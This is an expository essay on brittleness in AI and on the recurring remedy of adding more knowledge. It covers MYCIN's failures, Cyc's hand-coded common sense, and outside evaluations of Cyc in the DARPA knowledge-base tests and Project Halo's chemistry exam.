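# More knowledge and more data as the recurring cure for AI brittleness, from Cyc to reinforcement-learning environments

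## What brittleness means and why more knowledge seemed to be the cure

In artificial intelligence (AI), brittleness is the tendency of a system that does well on familiar cases to fail abruptly, often without detecting the failure, on cases its builders did not foresee. Researchers in the early 1980s used the word for the expert systems of the day, and many of them concluded that the programs knew too little and needed more knowledge. That advice has lasted decades longer than expert systems, and the reasoning has stayed much the same even as the material has changed from hand-written facts to web pages to simulated training tasks. The reasoning depends on coverage, meaning the range of situations for which a system has relevant knowledge, data or training experience. At the edge of that range, the material becomes sparse or runs out. It is still an open question whether wider coverage removes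 brittleness or only moves the point where it begins.

### An expert system at work

An expert system is a program meant to give specialist advice in one narrow subject. One of the best known is MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on treating bacterial infections of the blood and, later, meningitis. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes two main parts of such a program. The knowledge base stores explicit statements, which in MYCIN are mostly rules of the form "if A and B, then C". The inference engine is general machinery that applies the rules and contains no medical knowledge.

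MYCIN's engine worked backwards from a goal. To determine whether C was true, for example, it looked up the rule "if B, then C", and then, to determine B, the rule "if A, then B". If no rule concluded A, the program asked the physician. A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions. Each rule had a number for the strength of its evidence, and the program weighed the support for and against the candidates on a fixed list of 120 organisms. The builders' retrospective, *Major Lessons from This Work* (1984), puts the whole knowledge base at 450 rules and about 1,000 further facts.

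MYCIN performed well within its subject. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) took ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital and collected ten prescriptions for each. One was MYCIN's and one was the treatment the patient had actually received; the rest came from five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight outside specialists graded the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer. They rated MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time. The five faculty members averaged 55.5%, the best of them reached 62.5%, and the student got 30%. Ten cases is a small sample, and MYCIN's lead over the best specialist comes to two ratings out of eighty, so it is safer to conclude that MYCIN was as good as the specialists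 than that it was better.

### How MYCIN failed

John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist who had been arguing for programs with common sense since 1958, looked for the places where expert systems failed. His lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1983) describes what happens when a user tells MYCIN that a patient has the cholera bacterium in his intestines. The program recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die from loss of fluids long before that. MYCIN's variables could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death, and the program did not predict how a treatment would affect a patient over time.

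McCarthy also entered amniotic fluid as the site of a male patient's infection, and MYCIN accepted it. The program had a rule that male patients are not pregnant. Its builders had added the rule to avoid pointless questions when the patient was a man, and it worked for that purpose, but nothing connected it to amniotic fluid.

By "brittle", McCarthy meant that expert systems are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers planned and usually do not recognise their own limitations. MYCIN could have the first problem without the second. Physicians came to understand Legionnaires' disease after the program was finished, so someone would have had to add the new bacterium by hand. Until then, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response" for any unfamiliar organism. The user can see that failure, but the cholera answer is worse because it looks exactly like good advice.

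The harm such an answer does depends on who reads it. McCarthy expected a physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treating too, and to look elsewhere for how to do it. In ordinary use the doctor supplied the common sense, and McCarthy thought it unclear whether MYCIN needed any of its own. He was more certain that many other kinds of program did.

### The plateau and the rusty car

Four years later, in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) described an expert system as operating on a high plateau of competence, then falling off steeply when it reaches the end of its knowledge. People fall off too, but their plateau is much broader and their descent gentler, because they can fall back on layers of weaker, more general knowledge that an expert system lacks. An engineer with an unfamiliar faulty circuit, for example, can try general electronics, then the component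 handbook, then an analogy with leaks in water pipes, and can finally switch the circuit off and on or hit it.

Their example was a skin-disease program that might examine a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body and diagnose measles. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006), a later paper from the company that develops Cyc, gives a fuller version in which the patient is a 1969 Chevrolet. The program asks whether there are spots, what colour they are and whether there are more on the trunk than elsewhere. The user answers truthfully, and the program diagnoses measles. It lacks a fact that no dermatologist would think to mention, which is that cars do not catch diseases. AI researchers call this kind of knowledge common sense, meaning everyday knowledge that people assume others have and so rarely write down.

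A program can be brittle even when it is used for its intended job. In a second example from the same paper, a car loan program approves an applicant who reports being eighteen years old and having spent twenty years in the same job, probably because of a typing slip. A program can fail like this on any case within its subject where the inputs combine in a way that the people who wrote the rules never pictured.

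Lenat and Feigenbaum gave a similar example from a factory. Someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would realise that the machine is still fine for large parts but that a small one might drop through. A typical scheduling program describes the machine at one fixed level of detail, chosen because it was enough for scheduling. That description leaves out the base plate, so the program can't represent the hole.

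### Why the answer was more knowledge

Experience supported the preference for knowledge over better methods of reasoning. Feigenbaum had helped to build DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules from laboratory data. For one compound, with the formula C20H43N, the limits of three-dimensional space alone left 42,867,912 candidate structures. Adding the rules of chemical valence cut the number to 14,715,814. Rules of thumb for reading mass spectra reduced it to 1,284,792, and first principles of chemistry reduced it to 1,074,648. Adding rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data left one candidate.

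Lenat and Feigenbaum took results like this to mean that a lack of knowledge, and no longer the control of reasoning, was holding programs back. They estimated that for many useful tasks, only 50 to 1,000 rules would make a program competent, and about as many again would take it much of the way to an expert's command of the rare cases.

DENDRAL is strong evidence of what knowledge does within a subject, but it doesn't show whether broader knowledge would prevent failures outside that subject, such as diagnosing a car with measles. "On the Thresholds of Knowledge" called the claim that breadth would help in unexpected situations a hypothesis because the hard evidence for it was thinner.

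Getting knowledge into the program took the most work, a problem AI researchers called the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. *Major Lessons from This Work* describes it from the builders' own experience. Specialists could not simply recite the rules they used. A knowledge engineer, someone who understood the program, had to help them put the rules into words, test the rules on real cases, show the specialists the errors, and revise. First versions were often too general. Specialists sometimes thought in different concepts, and the team had no tool for reconciling them. Its best solution was to put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent.

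The MYCIN group tried to depend less on knowledge engineers, but was largely unsuccessful. It considered having a program read journal articles, but decided that simplifying the articles for the program would take as much intellectual effort as writing the rules directly. Learning rules automatically from cases raised a different problem. When a chain of several rules leads to a wrong conclusion, it takes considerable expertise to tell which rule is at fault.

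In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) treated brittleness and knowledge acquisition as two bottlenecks with a single remedy, a very large knowledge base of facts about the everyday world. Programs could fall back on this general knowledge when they met unforeseen problems. A large knowledge base would also make further knowledge easier to add. People building expert systems already saved time by copying and editing a similar existing entry. A couple of hundred entries often don't include a close match, but one becomes more likely as the knowledge base grows, so on this view the early entries would be the hardest to add.

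### The inference, and what it leaves out

The proposal rests on the inference that the system failed because it lacked something, so the remedy is to supply it. Every later version of the cure has repeated this inference. Panton and colleagues still reasoned this way in 2006, when they attributed the brittleness of expert systems mainly to a lack of common sense, such as the knowledge that inanimate objects don't get diseases.

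After almost any failure, someone can name a fact that would have prevented it. This doesn't show that more knowledge would cure brittleness. There may be too many missing facts to supply, and even a program that has the right fact, as MYCIN had the fact that men are not pregnant, may not use it at the right moment.

McCarthy agreed with much of the diagnosis, since he wanted programs to have far more common sense, but he doubted that if-then rules could express it. His example was the fact that two colliding objects often make a noise. A person can use this to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain a noise, or to explain why there wasn't one. A MYCIN-style rule captures the fact only as a step in one procedure, so each use needs its own rule. MYCIN's builders admitted that they were always tempted to add more rules before changing the whole framework, and would therefore be slow to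 discover its fundamental limitations. If they were right, each successful patch not only takes work but also delays the discovery that the design is at fault.

### Three effects that wider coverage might have

To say that more knowledge "fixes brittleness" is to run together three separate claims.

At its most modest, added knowledge fills a particular gap. In his notes for the lecture, *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), McCarthy says that fixing the amniotic-fluid bug means modifying some existing rules and adding one. This is not very difficult, but it requires having read at least part of the program. MYCIN would then reject amniotic fluid for men but still accept other absurd combinations.

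A larger claim is that more coverage lowers the overall failure rate. Some simple arithmetic shows how this works. Let *c* be the share of cases met in use that fall inside coverage, *e* the failure rate on those cases, and *b* the failure rate beyond coverage. Then:

overall failure rate = *c* × *e* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

If *e* were 5% and *b* were 60%, both invented figures, raising coverage from 80% of cases to 95% would cut the overall error rate from 16% to just under 8%. That would be a real improvement, but the system would still get 60% of the cases outside its coverage wrong. It is also hard to increase *c* quickly, because unusual cases are individually rare but common as a group.

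The most ambitious claim is about *b* itself. It holds that a system with enough coverage behaves differently on cases outside that coverage. The system might fail less often on them, as Lenat and Feigenbaum's engineer does by falling back on general knowledge, or it might fail just as often but give warning. For example, a skin-disease program that declined to diagnose anything other than a person would have handled the Chevrolet correctly without any knowledge of rust.

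These claims need different tests. Rerunning a failed case shows whether somebody has filled that gap, and an average score on a representative sample measures the overall rate. Neither reveals much about *b*, which has to be tested with cases chosen from areas where knowledge, data or training is thin. Results for every later form of the cure should be checked against all three.

Those forms differ mainly in where the extra coverage comes from. Cyc, which Lenat began in 1984, was an attempt to write common sense down by hand as formal statements. ConceptNet and NELL collected everyday knowledge from volunteers and from web pages. Researchers working on language replaced written rules with statistics from very large amounts of web text. Pretraining trains a large neural network on a broad body of text or images before it is used for any specific task. Retrieval augmentation fetches documents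 or facts relevant to a question and gives them to a model along with it. The most recent form trains models by trial and reward in large numbers of reinforcement-learning (RL) environments, which are simulated settings with tasks and an automatic grader.

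## Cyc: writing common sense down by hand

Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began Cyc in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997), the philosopher Jack Copeland puts the initial budget at $50 million. The team started from encyclopedia articles but mainly wanted the common sense that those articles leave out.

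### Two programs that ran out of discoveries

Before Cyc, Lenat worked on machine discovery. His program AM, finished in 1976, began with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, which are rules of thumb for altering concepts and judging the results. It had no set target, and it reached ideas such as prime numbers before it stopped producing interesting results. Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also invent new heuristics. It ran for several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen subjects before it stalled too.

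Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected computing time to be the limit, but they concluded that both programs had started with too little knowledge. A program learns by relating new things to the knowledge it already has, so one that starts with little knowledge can't learn much. Nobody could test this explanation at the time, because there was no large body of everyday knowledge to give Eurisko. The programs might also have stalled because they were poor at judging which discoveries to pursue.

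In a 1995 account of the project, Lenat argued that a program could not first acquire common sense by reading, because it would need common sense to understand the text. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators, although the grammar is the same. Lenat saw no alternative to writing about a million statements by hand, after which reading and machine learning could take over. He recalled that he and Shepherd had thought their chance of success was small.

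### The knowledge principle and the breadth hypothesis

Lenat and Feigenbaum gave the theory behind this in 1987. Their knowledge principle, which they drew from DENDRAL and later expert systems, holds that a system performs well mainly because of its specific knowledge of its subject.

In "On the Thresholds of Knowledge", Lenat and Feigenbaum drew a program's performance as a curve that rises with its knowledge, and marked three thresholds on it. At the well-formedness threshold, the program has just enough knowledge to state the problem. Each further piece of knowledge then improves performance more than the last, up to the competence threshold, where the program matches an ordinary practitioner. Beyond that, new knowledge mostly covers rare cases, until the program reaches the total expert threshold and handles almost all of them. Nobody yet considers the knowledge past that point relevant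 to the task.

According to the breadth hypothesis, this seemingly irrelevant knowledge matters when something unexpected happens, because a problem solver then often has to fall back on more general knowledge, like the engineer with the faulty circuit, or find an analogy in a distant field. The hypothesis is a claim about *b*, the failure rate beyond coverage.

Lenat and colleagues illustrated analogy with a doctor who has run out of ideas and starts to think of a disease as an enemy in war. If the knowledge base had a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy from within but no medical counterpart, Cyc would propose one by replacing soldiers with bacteria and weapons with drugs. The team admitted that it was hard to find an example that didn't look contrived. Matching can also produce meaningless analogies, such as one between juries and doughnuts because both come in twelves.

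Lenat and Feigenbaum thought analogies work because the world has a moderate number of kinds of cause, so two things that look alike often share a cause and therefore other properties that nobody has noticed yet. That is plausible, but in 1987 they had not yet shown it with a program.

### One encyclopedia article, taken apart

The 1985 plan was to encode about 400 articles, one of each type, from a one-volume desk encyclopedia. Lenat and colleagues counted two articles as the same type if someone could easily produce one by copying and editing the other. By this test, the articles on lions and tigers were the same type, but those on cheese and cheesemaking were not.

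Their first article was on coke, the fuel. It described coke as a hard, grey, porous substance, rich in carbon, which remains after bituminous coal is heated without air and which blast furnaces use to extract metal from ore. The team began with these stated facts. They put them in a frame, which is a record for one concept with named slots for its properties. Slightly shortened, it looked like this:

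```
Coke
  basicKindOf:         SolidFuelSubstances
  color:               Gray
  hardness:            High
  porosity:            High
  usedAsInputTo:       Smelting
  createdAsResidueIn:  Coking
```

The hardness slot caused trouble as soon as the team tried to answer questions with it. Coke is hard compared with coal but not with diamond, so they replaced the slot with one that compares coke with other solid fuels. An article on grebes, a family of water birds, caused more trouble because "small wings" could mean six different things, including short for a water bird and short for the grebe's own body. The team gave each meaning its own kind of slot.

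Next, the team moved each fact up to the most general frame for which it held. The irrigation frame began with a long description of how water gets to the fields. Almost all of this was true of transporting anything, so the team moved it to a frame called Transporting. The irrigation frame kept little more than its pipes and ditches and its sources of energy, such as pumps and gravity. The team could then quickly add evaporation, the movement of clouds, and rain, because each is also a kind of transporting.

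Then they wrote down what the coke article had left unstated. If you split a piece of coke, both halves are coke. Fuels store energy for later, and using them normally consumes them. People run industrial processes because the products are worth more than the materials, which is why they turn coal into coke. The team was surprised by how much of this common sense concerned economics and human motives. Explaining one unstated fact could require others, but the team found that these chains soon ended at motives, economics and everyday physics.

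Throughout, the Cyc team collected questions that a reader of the article should be able to answer. When Cyc got one wrong, they added the missing fact or reasoning method. They also planned to recheck older articles occasionally. These questions could expose only gaps close to the articles the team had already encoded.

### What it takes to know that Wellington heard the news

Readers use common sense to infer what a text leaves out. Lenat and colleagues took an example from McCarthy: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Any reader concludes that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard about his death.

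Four general facts lead to that conclusion. People react to an event only if they are aware of it and care about it. To be aware of it, they must be alive and either witness it or hear of it. Nobody can be in two places at once, and each person lives for one continuous stretch of time.

These facts establish that Wellington must have heard the news, but they don't explain why it would have reached him. If Napoleon's barber had died on St Helena that day, nobody would expect Wellington to hear about it. The team therefore listed seven more facts, including that what famous people do is widely publicised, that rivals take a special interest in each other, and that European countries had been in regular contact for centuries.

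They then asked why anyone would pass the news along, and answered that listeners are curious and that people who bring news feel important. To represent these motives, they wrote a tree of human goals, with self-preservation, preservation of the species and emotional well-being at the top. They called the tree incomplete and naive. Cyc would normally use the shallow rule about famous people, and would reason about motives only when that rule failed to explain something.

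This is a lot of work for two short sentences. Cyc's builders hoped they would not have to repeat it, since most of the facts also apply to any other news about a famous person.

### Finding exceptions that nobody wrote down

The 1985 paper also gives an example aimed at expert systems. A medical program has the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have *x*?" and the patient says yes, then the patient has *x*. The rule fails when someone lies or misunderstands.

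Lenat and colleagues pointed out that the rule looks sensible only because people already understand its words. To the program, it is no more meaningful than "if F083(A,B,C) is D, then F002(B,C) follows." Under their design, the medical expert would have to connect each term to a concept already in Cyc. For example, asking a question in an interview is a kind of querying, which is a kind of two-way communication, and so on up to more general concepts. The frames for these concepts list conditions for success, such as that the listener understands the message and that the person answering remembers correctly.

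Cyc collects these conditions and negates them to find exceptions that no medical expert had to think of. The patient may have misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer, or not wanted to tell the truth. The doctor may have misunderstood the reply, misremembered what it meant, or not wanted to ask.

This is how broad knowledge could help with an unforeseen case. But the method produces possibilities without showing which one applies to the patient, and there are always more. The patient might be deaf, or the room might be noisy. The team planned to rule some out with more general knowledge, such as that doctors serve their patients and so are unlikely to mislead them on purpose.

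### From frames to logic

Frames suit facts that give one concept one value. Lenat reported in 1995 that they were awkward for facts like "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", for one country's beliefs about what another wanted, and for statements about other statements. The team therefore moved to CycL, a language that extends predicate logic. Predicate logic is a formal notation for properties and relations that includes words for "all" and "some".

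Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*, explain its two basic relations. The relation *isa* says that a thing belongs to a collection, and *genls* says that one collection lies entirely within another. A general rule connects them, in which names beginning with a question mark stand for anything:

```
(implies
  (and (genls ?TYPE1 ?TYPE2)
       (isa ?X ?TYPE1))
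  (isa ?X ?TYPE2))
```

One of their examples is the gathering in 1520 at which Martin Luther burned a papal document:

```
Given:     (isa BurningOfPapalBull SocialGathering)
Given:     (genls SocialGathering Event)
Conclude:  (isa BurningOfPapalBull Event)
```

Everything in Cyc about events in general now applies to this one. Because it is a social gathering, people must also have attended it.

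Other assertions restrict what a relation can connect. The relation *biologicalMother* takes an animal as its first argument and a female animal as its second, so Cyc rejects a statement that someone's mother is a prime number. A similar restriction on what can have a disease would have ruled out a diagnosis of measles for a Chevrolet.

Most assertions in Cyc are true only by default. Lenat noted that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, though heart surgery is an exception. The team first gave each assertion a number for its certainty, as MYCIN's builders did with rules. This became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. The team switched to treating assertions as true unless something counts against them and, where necessary, stating that one assertion is less likely than another. Cyc then weighs the arguments for and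 against a conclusion.

The team also placed each assertion in one or more contexts, called microtheories. One might cover office life and another a story in which vampires prowl at night. Each has to be consistent within itself, but two of them can contradict each other. Lenat and Feigenbaum had defended this approach by noting that physicists worked for decades with incompatible wave and particle models of light. Contexts let the knowledge base grow without having to be consistent as a whole. They also create a new way to fail, because having the right fact doesn't help if Cyc is reasoning in the wrong context.

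Cyc also has too many entries to try every inference, since a million entries allow about a trillion one-step inferences that combine two of them. The designers therefore separated what Cyc states from how it reasons. Specialised modules handle common kinds of problem, and heuristics identify when each module applies. This separation partly answers McCarthy's complaint that a MYCIN rule ties a fact to a single use. In exchange, Lenat gave up completeness, the guarantee that a system will find every conclusion that follows from its facts, so Cyc can miss an answer even when it has everything it needs.

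### A million frames in a decade

Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a knowledge base of under a million frames would bring a significant gain in performance. They thought it would take about two person-centuries of work, $50 million and a decade. They cited three calculations that came out near a million:

- For Cyc, 30,000 encyclopedia articles at 30 frames each make 900,000.
- A Japanese electronic dictionary project counted 200,000 words, with one frame per word for each of a few languages.
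- Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at MIT, assumed four new long-term memories an hour from birth to adulthood. Over roughly 200,000 hours, that makes 800,000.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three calculations count different things. Lenat and Feigenbaum also set aside much larger figures based on neurons and synapses, arguing that nobody knew how brains store memories.

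In 1985, Lenat and colleagues estimated that encoding the 30,000 articles would take 150 person-years. They expected each person to encode one paragraph a day, 200 days a year, and most of the articles were one paragraph long. They planned to write the first 1% of the articles and half of the common sense themselves, slowly. A group of 10 to 50 lightly trained people would then add the other 99% of the articles by copying and editing.

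The estimate depends heavily on how quickly the number of new common-sense frames per article falls. In autumn 1985, an average article needed dozens. The team guessed that after a few thousand articles the average would settle at about 0.1. If so, the last 27,000 articles would add only about 2,700 frames. If the average stayed at two dozen, they would add nearly 650,000, and lightly trained staff would have to write them.

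Hand-coding was the first of three stages that Lenat and Feigenbaum planned over three decades. Once Cyc had enough knowledge, it would learn faster by reading text and absorbing databases than by having people type facts in. When it reached the limits of what humanity knows, it would have to make its own discoveries, as AM and Eurisko had tried to do with almost no knowledge to build on. Lenat and Feigenbaum called the evidence strong for the breadth hypothesis, moderate for the three stages, and only suggestive for finishing within the century.

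### The tests the founders set themselves

In 1985, Lenat and colleagues listed eight goals for Cyc and said how they would measure each. Most of the goals concerned building the system, so the team would track how often a new article forced a change to the language, how quickly people could enter facts, and whether a large staff used the same terms in the same way. They said they would have reason to rethink the whole project if, after a few years, they were nowhere near encoding one article of each type.

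Two of the goals directly concern brittleness. One was for Cyc to find analogies that would help an expert system when it got stuck. The team would connect Cyc to working programs and count how often analogy, rather than general knowledge, got them unstuck. If it rarely did, the team would re-examine how people use analogies and consider that analogy might be less useful than they had thought. The other goal was to measure how much the connected programs improved overall.

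Poor results on that last test would not have been clear evidence against the hypothesis. The team said in advance that Cyc might need to approach its full size before other programs benefited, or that those programs might have to be written inside Cyc. Both were reasonable possibilities, but they allowed any failure before Cyc reached full size to be attributed to too little knowledge.

### Early objections

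Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledged that their approach did not suit perception or movement, and that nobody yet had good ways to represent time, space or belief. They argued that Cyc only had to describe perception well enough to reason about people who see and move. For time and belief, they planned to build whatever representations the encyclopedia and newspaper articles turned out to need.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, went further in "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia" (1991), a response to a longer version of "On the Thresholds of Knowledge". He objected that Lenat and Feigenbaum had moved from sweeping hypotheses to engineering details without addressing the questions in between, such as what gives a representation its meaning. He held that meaning depends on the situation and on how an agent uses the representation while acting in the world, and that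 a store of explicit statements would leave much of this out.

Lenat and Feigenbaum had already responded in 1987 to people who wanted more theory first. They argued that intelligence was too poorly understood for that, and that researchers should build large programs and learn from the surprises. Lenat reported that the Cyc team at first stripped assertions of as much context as possible and put them in one common pool, but later had to change Cyc's language so that each assertion carried its contexts. Smith was right that context mattered, but the team learned this by building the system, as Lenat and Feigenbaum had recommended.

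Adding contexts does not address the point about acting in the world. Lenat himself complained that the terms in the medical rule were empty labels to the program. Cyc connects those labels to many others, but those are labels too. This matters for brittleness only if the missing contact with the world leads to wrong answers, which tests can show.

Lenat and R. V. Guha described Cyc's design in a 1990 book, *Building Large Knowledge-Based Systems*. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published several reviews of it, including those by Elkan and Greiner (1993) and Sowa (1993). Copeland later examined how Lenat and Guha treated substances, causes, inconsistent beliefs and the frame problem (working out what an action leaves unchanged), and found their solutions disappointing.

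Lenat did not claim to have general solutions to these problems, which philosophers had worked on for four thousand years. His team instead wrote sets of small theories that together covered the common cases. Cyc has several models of time, for example, each in its own context. This is sensible engineering, but it doesn't cover the uncommon cases, where expert systems had failed. In 1995 Lenat asked how far people would get with something simpler that lacked common sense, and answered that nobody knew and that people would find out from experience.

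## What outside tests of Cyc found

Most information about Cyc's performance comes from Cycorp, the company that took over the project from the Austin consortium in the mid-1990s. Outsiders set the questions only a few times. The two largest of these tests were one in a US military research project in the late 1990s and a chemistry exam a few years later. Both compared Cyc with systems that had much less general knowledge, which is roughly what a test of the breadth hypothesis requires.

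### A crisis in the Persian Gulf

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the High-Performance Knowledge Bases project for three years, ending in fiscal year 1999, on a budget of $34 million. DARPA wanted developers to be able to build knowledge bases of about a million statements quickly by reusing what others had written. Its planners shared Lenat's view of brittleness. One of their examples was a program that schedules heavy-lift helicopters but contains no information about evacuating civilians, which makes it useless when many people have to be evacuated.

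The main test was set in an imagined conflict between Saudi Arabia and Iran in which Iran closes the Strait of Hormuz. Two competing teams built systems to answer questions an intelligence analyst might ask, such as what risks Iran would face in closing the strait, and each answer had to come with an explanation and sources. Teknowledge, a software company, worked with Cycorp and built its system on Cyc, which by then held slightly under a million axioms (statements that a reasoning program takes as given) covering roughly 50,000 terms. The other team, led by the defence contractor SAIC, combined several specialised knowledge bases under an upper ontology (a hierarchy of very general concepts) of about 3,000 terms, most of them from Cyc.

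To stop the teams from preparing answers to particular questions, the organisers published templates with blanks for the country, the type of action and so on. The blanks allowed billions of questions. The evaluation in June 1998 went through these steps:

1. The systems answered a first batch of about 110 new questions.
2. After four days of repairs, they answered the same questions again, along with a fresh batch of similar ones.
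3. The organisers changed the scenario, gave the teams several days to add knowledge about it, and set another new batch.
4. After four more days of repairs, the systems answered that batch again and then a last fresh one.

Both systems did better on each retest, and they scored about as well on the fresh questions as on the ones their builders had just worked on. The repairs therefore did more than fill particular gaps. But the fresh questions came from the same published templates, so these gains are weak evidence of how either system would handle a question nobody had anticipated.

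The Cyc-based system answered more questions than SAIC's, and got more of them right, in every batch. Of the questions each system answered, both got about 60% fully correct in the first test batch and about 70% on the retest. After the scenario changed, the Cyc-based system led by about ten percentage points. This is probably Cyc's most favourable result in an outside test, and it came after a change in the problem, as the breadth hypothesis would predict.

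The lead has other possible explanations, though. Cycorp and Teknowledge had added about 8,000 concepts and 80,000 assertions to Cyc for the first year's questions alone, and nobody can tell from the scores how much of the lead came from this new material and how much from the older common-sense knowledge. SAIC's system was also much less mature. To isolate the effect of breadth, someone would have to run the same system with and without the older general knowledge.

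A second test, on military engineering, required the system to work out how an enemy would get past a bombed bridge or a blocked tunnel and how long that would take. Cyc's general concepts saved work. Teknowledge's team wrote one rule, that you must have control over something to use it as a device. The rule covered clearing rubble with a recovery vehicle, breaching a minefield with a plough and cutting into a riverbank with a bulldozer, because Cyc already classed all these actions as the same general kind of event.

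Even so, the two strongest systems in this test did their planning outside Cyc. The University of Southern California's system attempted every problem, while George Mason University's attempted fewer but got more of them right. Two planners built inside Cyc ranked below them. The University of Edinburgh's was accurate on the few problems it attempted, and Teknowledge's attempted more with mixed results.

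*Issues with Meta-Knowledge* (Menzies, Althoff and colleagues, 2000) reports that the George Mason team also wrote new axioms faster than any other team in the project's first year, at 787 a day. The team used Disciple, a program that learns general rules from an expert's examples and explanations. Within two weeks, the knowledge base's coverage of the subject rose from about 40% to about 80%, with almost no loss of accuracy. In this narrow subject, machine learning was already useful without the large store of common sense that Lenat had thought it needed.

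### What builders could reuse

Cyc's founders had also expected new knowledge to become easier to add as the knowledge base grew. In *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?*, Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues (1999) looked for this effect in the first year of the DARPA project and found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others.

Figures for the second year come from SRI International, a California research institute on SAIC's team. Its researchers used a simple measure. If a new knowledge base needs *n* terms, and *k* of them already exist in an older one, then:

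rate of reuse = *k* / *n*

Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues (2000), in *Ontology Construction Tool Kit*, found that the upper ontology drawn from Cyc supplied 16% of the terms in their finished knowledge base. Their own version from the end of the first year supplied 21%, and the one from just before the final tests supplied 62%.

A team naturally gets more from its own recent work on the same problem than from a general ontology that others built for other purposes. The rates also varied a lot by subject. The upper ontology had every term the team needed for time and for paths such as pipelines. For geography, it could express that one country borders another, but the team had to define "eastern" and "western" itself.

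SRI took mostly vocabulary and classification from Cyc. For example, the team put ballistic missiles under Cyc's existing concept of weapons. The upper ontology had no if-then rules to reuse, so the study can't show whether Cyc's common-sense rules would have helped. The team also chose not to use most of the ontology. It began with 446 of the 16,434 axioms and ended with 2,544.

Reuse also took effort. *Using Prior Knowledge* (Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues, 2000) reports that translating Cyc's notation was easy, but the engineers then had to understand the ontology, extract the parts they needed and rewrite some of them to suit their own reasoning program. When they merged their knowledge base with one from Stanford University, they found that the two groups had represented one party's support for another's terrorist attack differently. One group had treated it as a separate kind of action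 and the other as a property that any action could have, so they held a meeting to settle it. Knowledge engineers also tended to prefer their own representations to other people's, often with no benefit to the system.

Menzies, a critic of this kind of reuse, compared it with reusing ordinary software. By one standard cost model, learning a module well enough to change a little of it takes as much effort as rewriting 60% of it. Menzies and colleagues conceded that the model describes program code and may not hold for ontologies. Their article also gives the other side's best example, a company that used a formal ontology and an automatic checker to reduce the time needed to lay out a truck cabin from four months' work to one day. Menzies replied that nobody had measured how much of the saving came from the ontology and how much from the checker.

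SRI's work also shows how a team could raise its marks without making its rules more reliable. One type of question was whether two national interests agree. SRI's first rule was that they agree if the same type of action serves both. The experts reviewing the answers objected that countries use economic sanctions for many goals, some of which conflict. SRI then tried a rule based on how the two interests were related in its classification. The experts preferred the new answers, but Chaudhri and colleagues considered the new rule just as flawed.

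DARPA followed this project with Rapid Knowledge Formation, which aimed to let subject experts enter knowledge with less help from engineers. Cycorp's own report describes KRAKEN, the entry system it built, and three annual evaluations. One of the project's tests used about ten pages of a biology textbook, but the test questions did not come from an established exam.

### Seventy pages of chemistry

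Project Halo used an established exam, Advanced Placement chemistry, which American high-school students can take for university credit. Vulcan, a company owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer new questions across the sciences. It first paid for a six-month pilot to find out what existing systems could do. Vulcan picked 70 textbook pages on chemical formulas, reactions in water and chemical equilibrium. It chose them partly because they were fairly self-contained and did not require a program to interpret diagrams or reason about uncertainty.

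Three teams had four months to turn the pages into formal statements:

- Ontoprise, a German company, started from nothing. It wrote 345 axioms for answering questions and another 138 rules for explaining the answers.
- SRI, working with Boeing and the University of Texas at Austin, already had a library of general concepts. Four chemists condensed the textbook pages into 35 pages of laws and terms, and the engineers encoded about 150 laws.
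- Cycorp entered a system called OpenHalo. It had the 6,000 concepts of OpenCyc, the free version of Cyc, along with 8,000 from the full version and 1,000 new ones.

Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times as large as either of the others. Vulcan then moved the finished systems to its own servers and released 100 questions that the teams had not seen. The teams spent two weeks translating the questions into their formal languages, and a committee checked that the translations neither added nor lost information. The test therefore measured the systems' knowledge and reasoning, but not their ability to read English.

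Three chemistry professors graded all three exams. Each of the 168 parts was worth up to one point for the answer and one for the explanation.

| Part of the exam | Graded parts | Correctness of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50 | SRI and Ontoprise about 70%, Cycorp slightly above 50% |
| Detailed answers, mostly calculations | 80 | Cycorp slightly ahead |
| Free-form answers, mostly about concepts | 38 | SRI clearly ahead |
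| Whole exam | 168 | SRI first, Ontoprise second, Cycorp third, with small gaps |

Most of the graders marked more than 40% of each of the three systems' answers correct. Vulcan compared this to a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, close to the human average of 2.82. The organisers had set a difficult test to expose the technology's weaknesses, and they had expected the systems to do worse.

Cyc was by far the slowest of the three systems. Ontoprise's system finished in about 2 hours and SRI's in about 5. Cycorp's ran for over 12 hours, crashed because of a memory leak, and then continued until time ran out. When the teams later ran improved versions, Ontoprise's took 9 minutes, SRI's 30 minutes and Cycorp's about 27 hours. The size of Cyc's knowledge base explains some of the difference.

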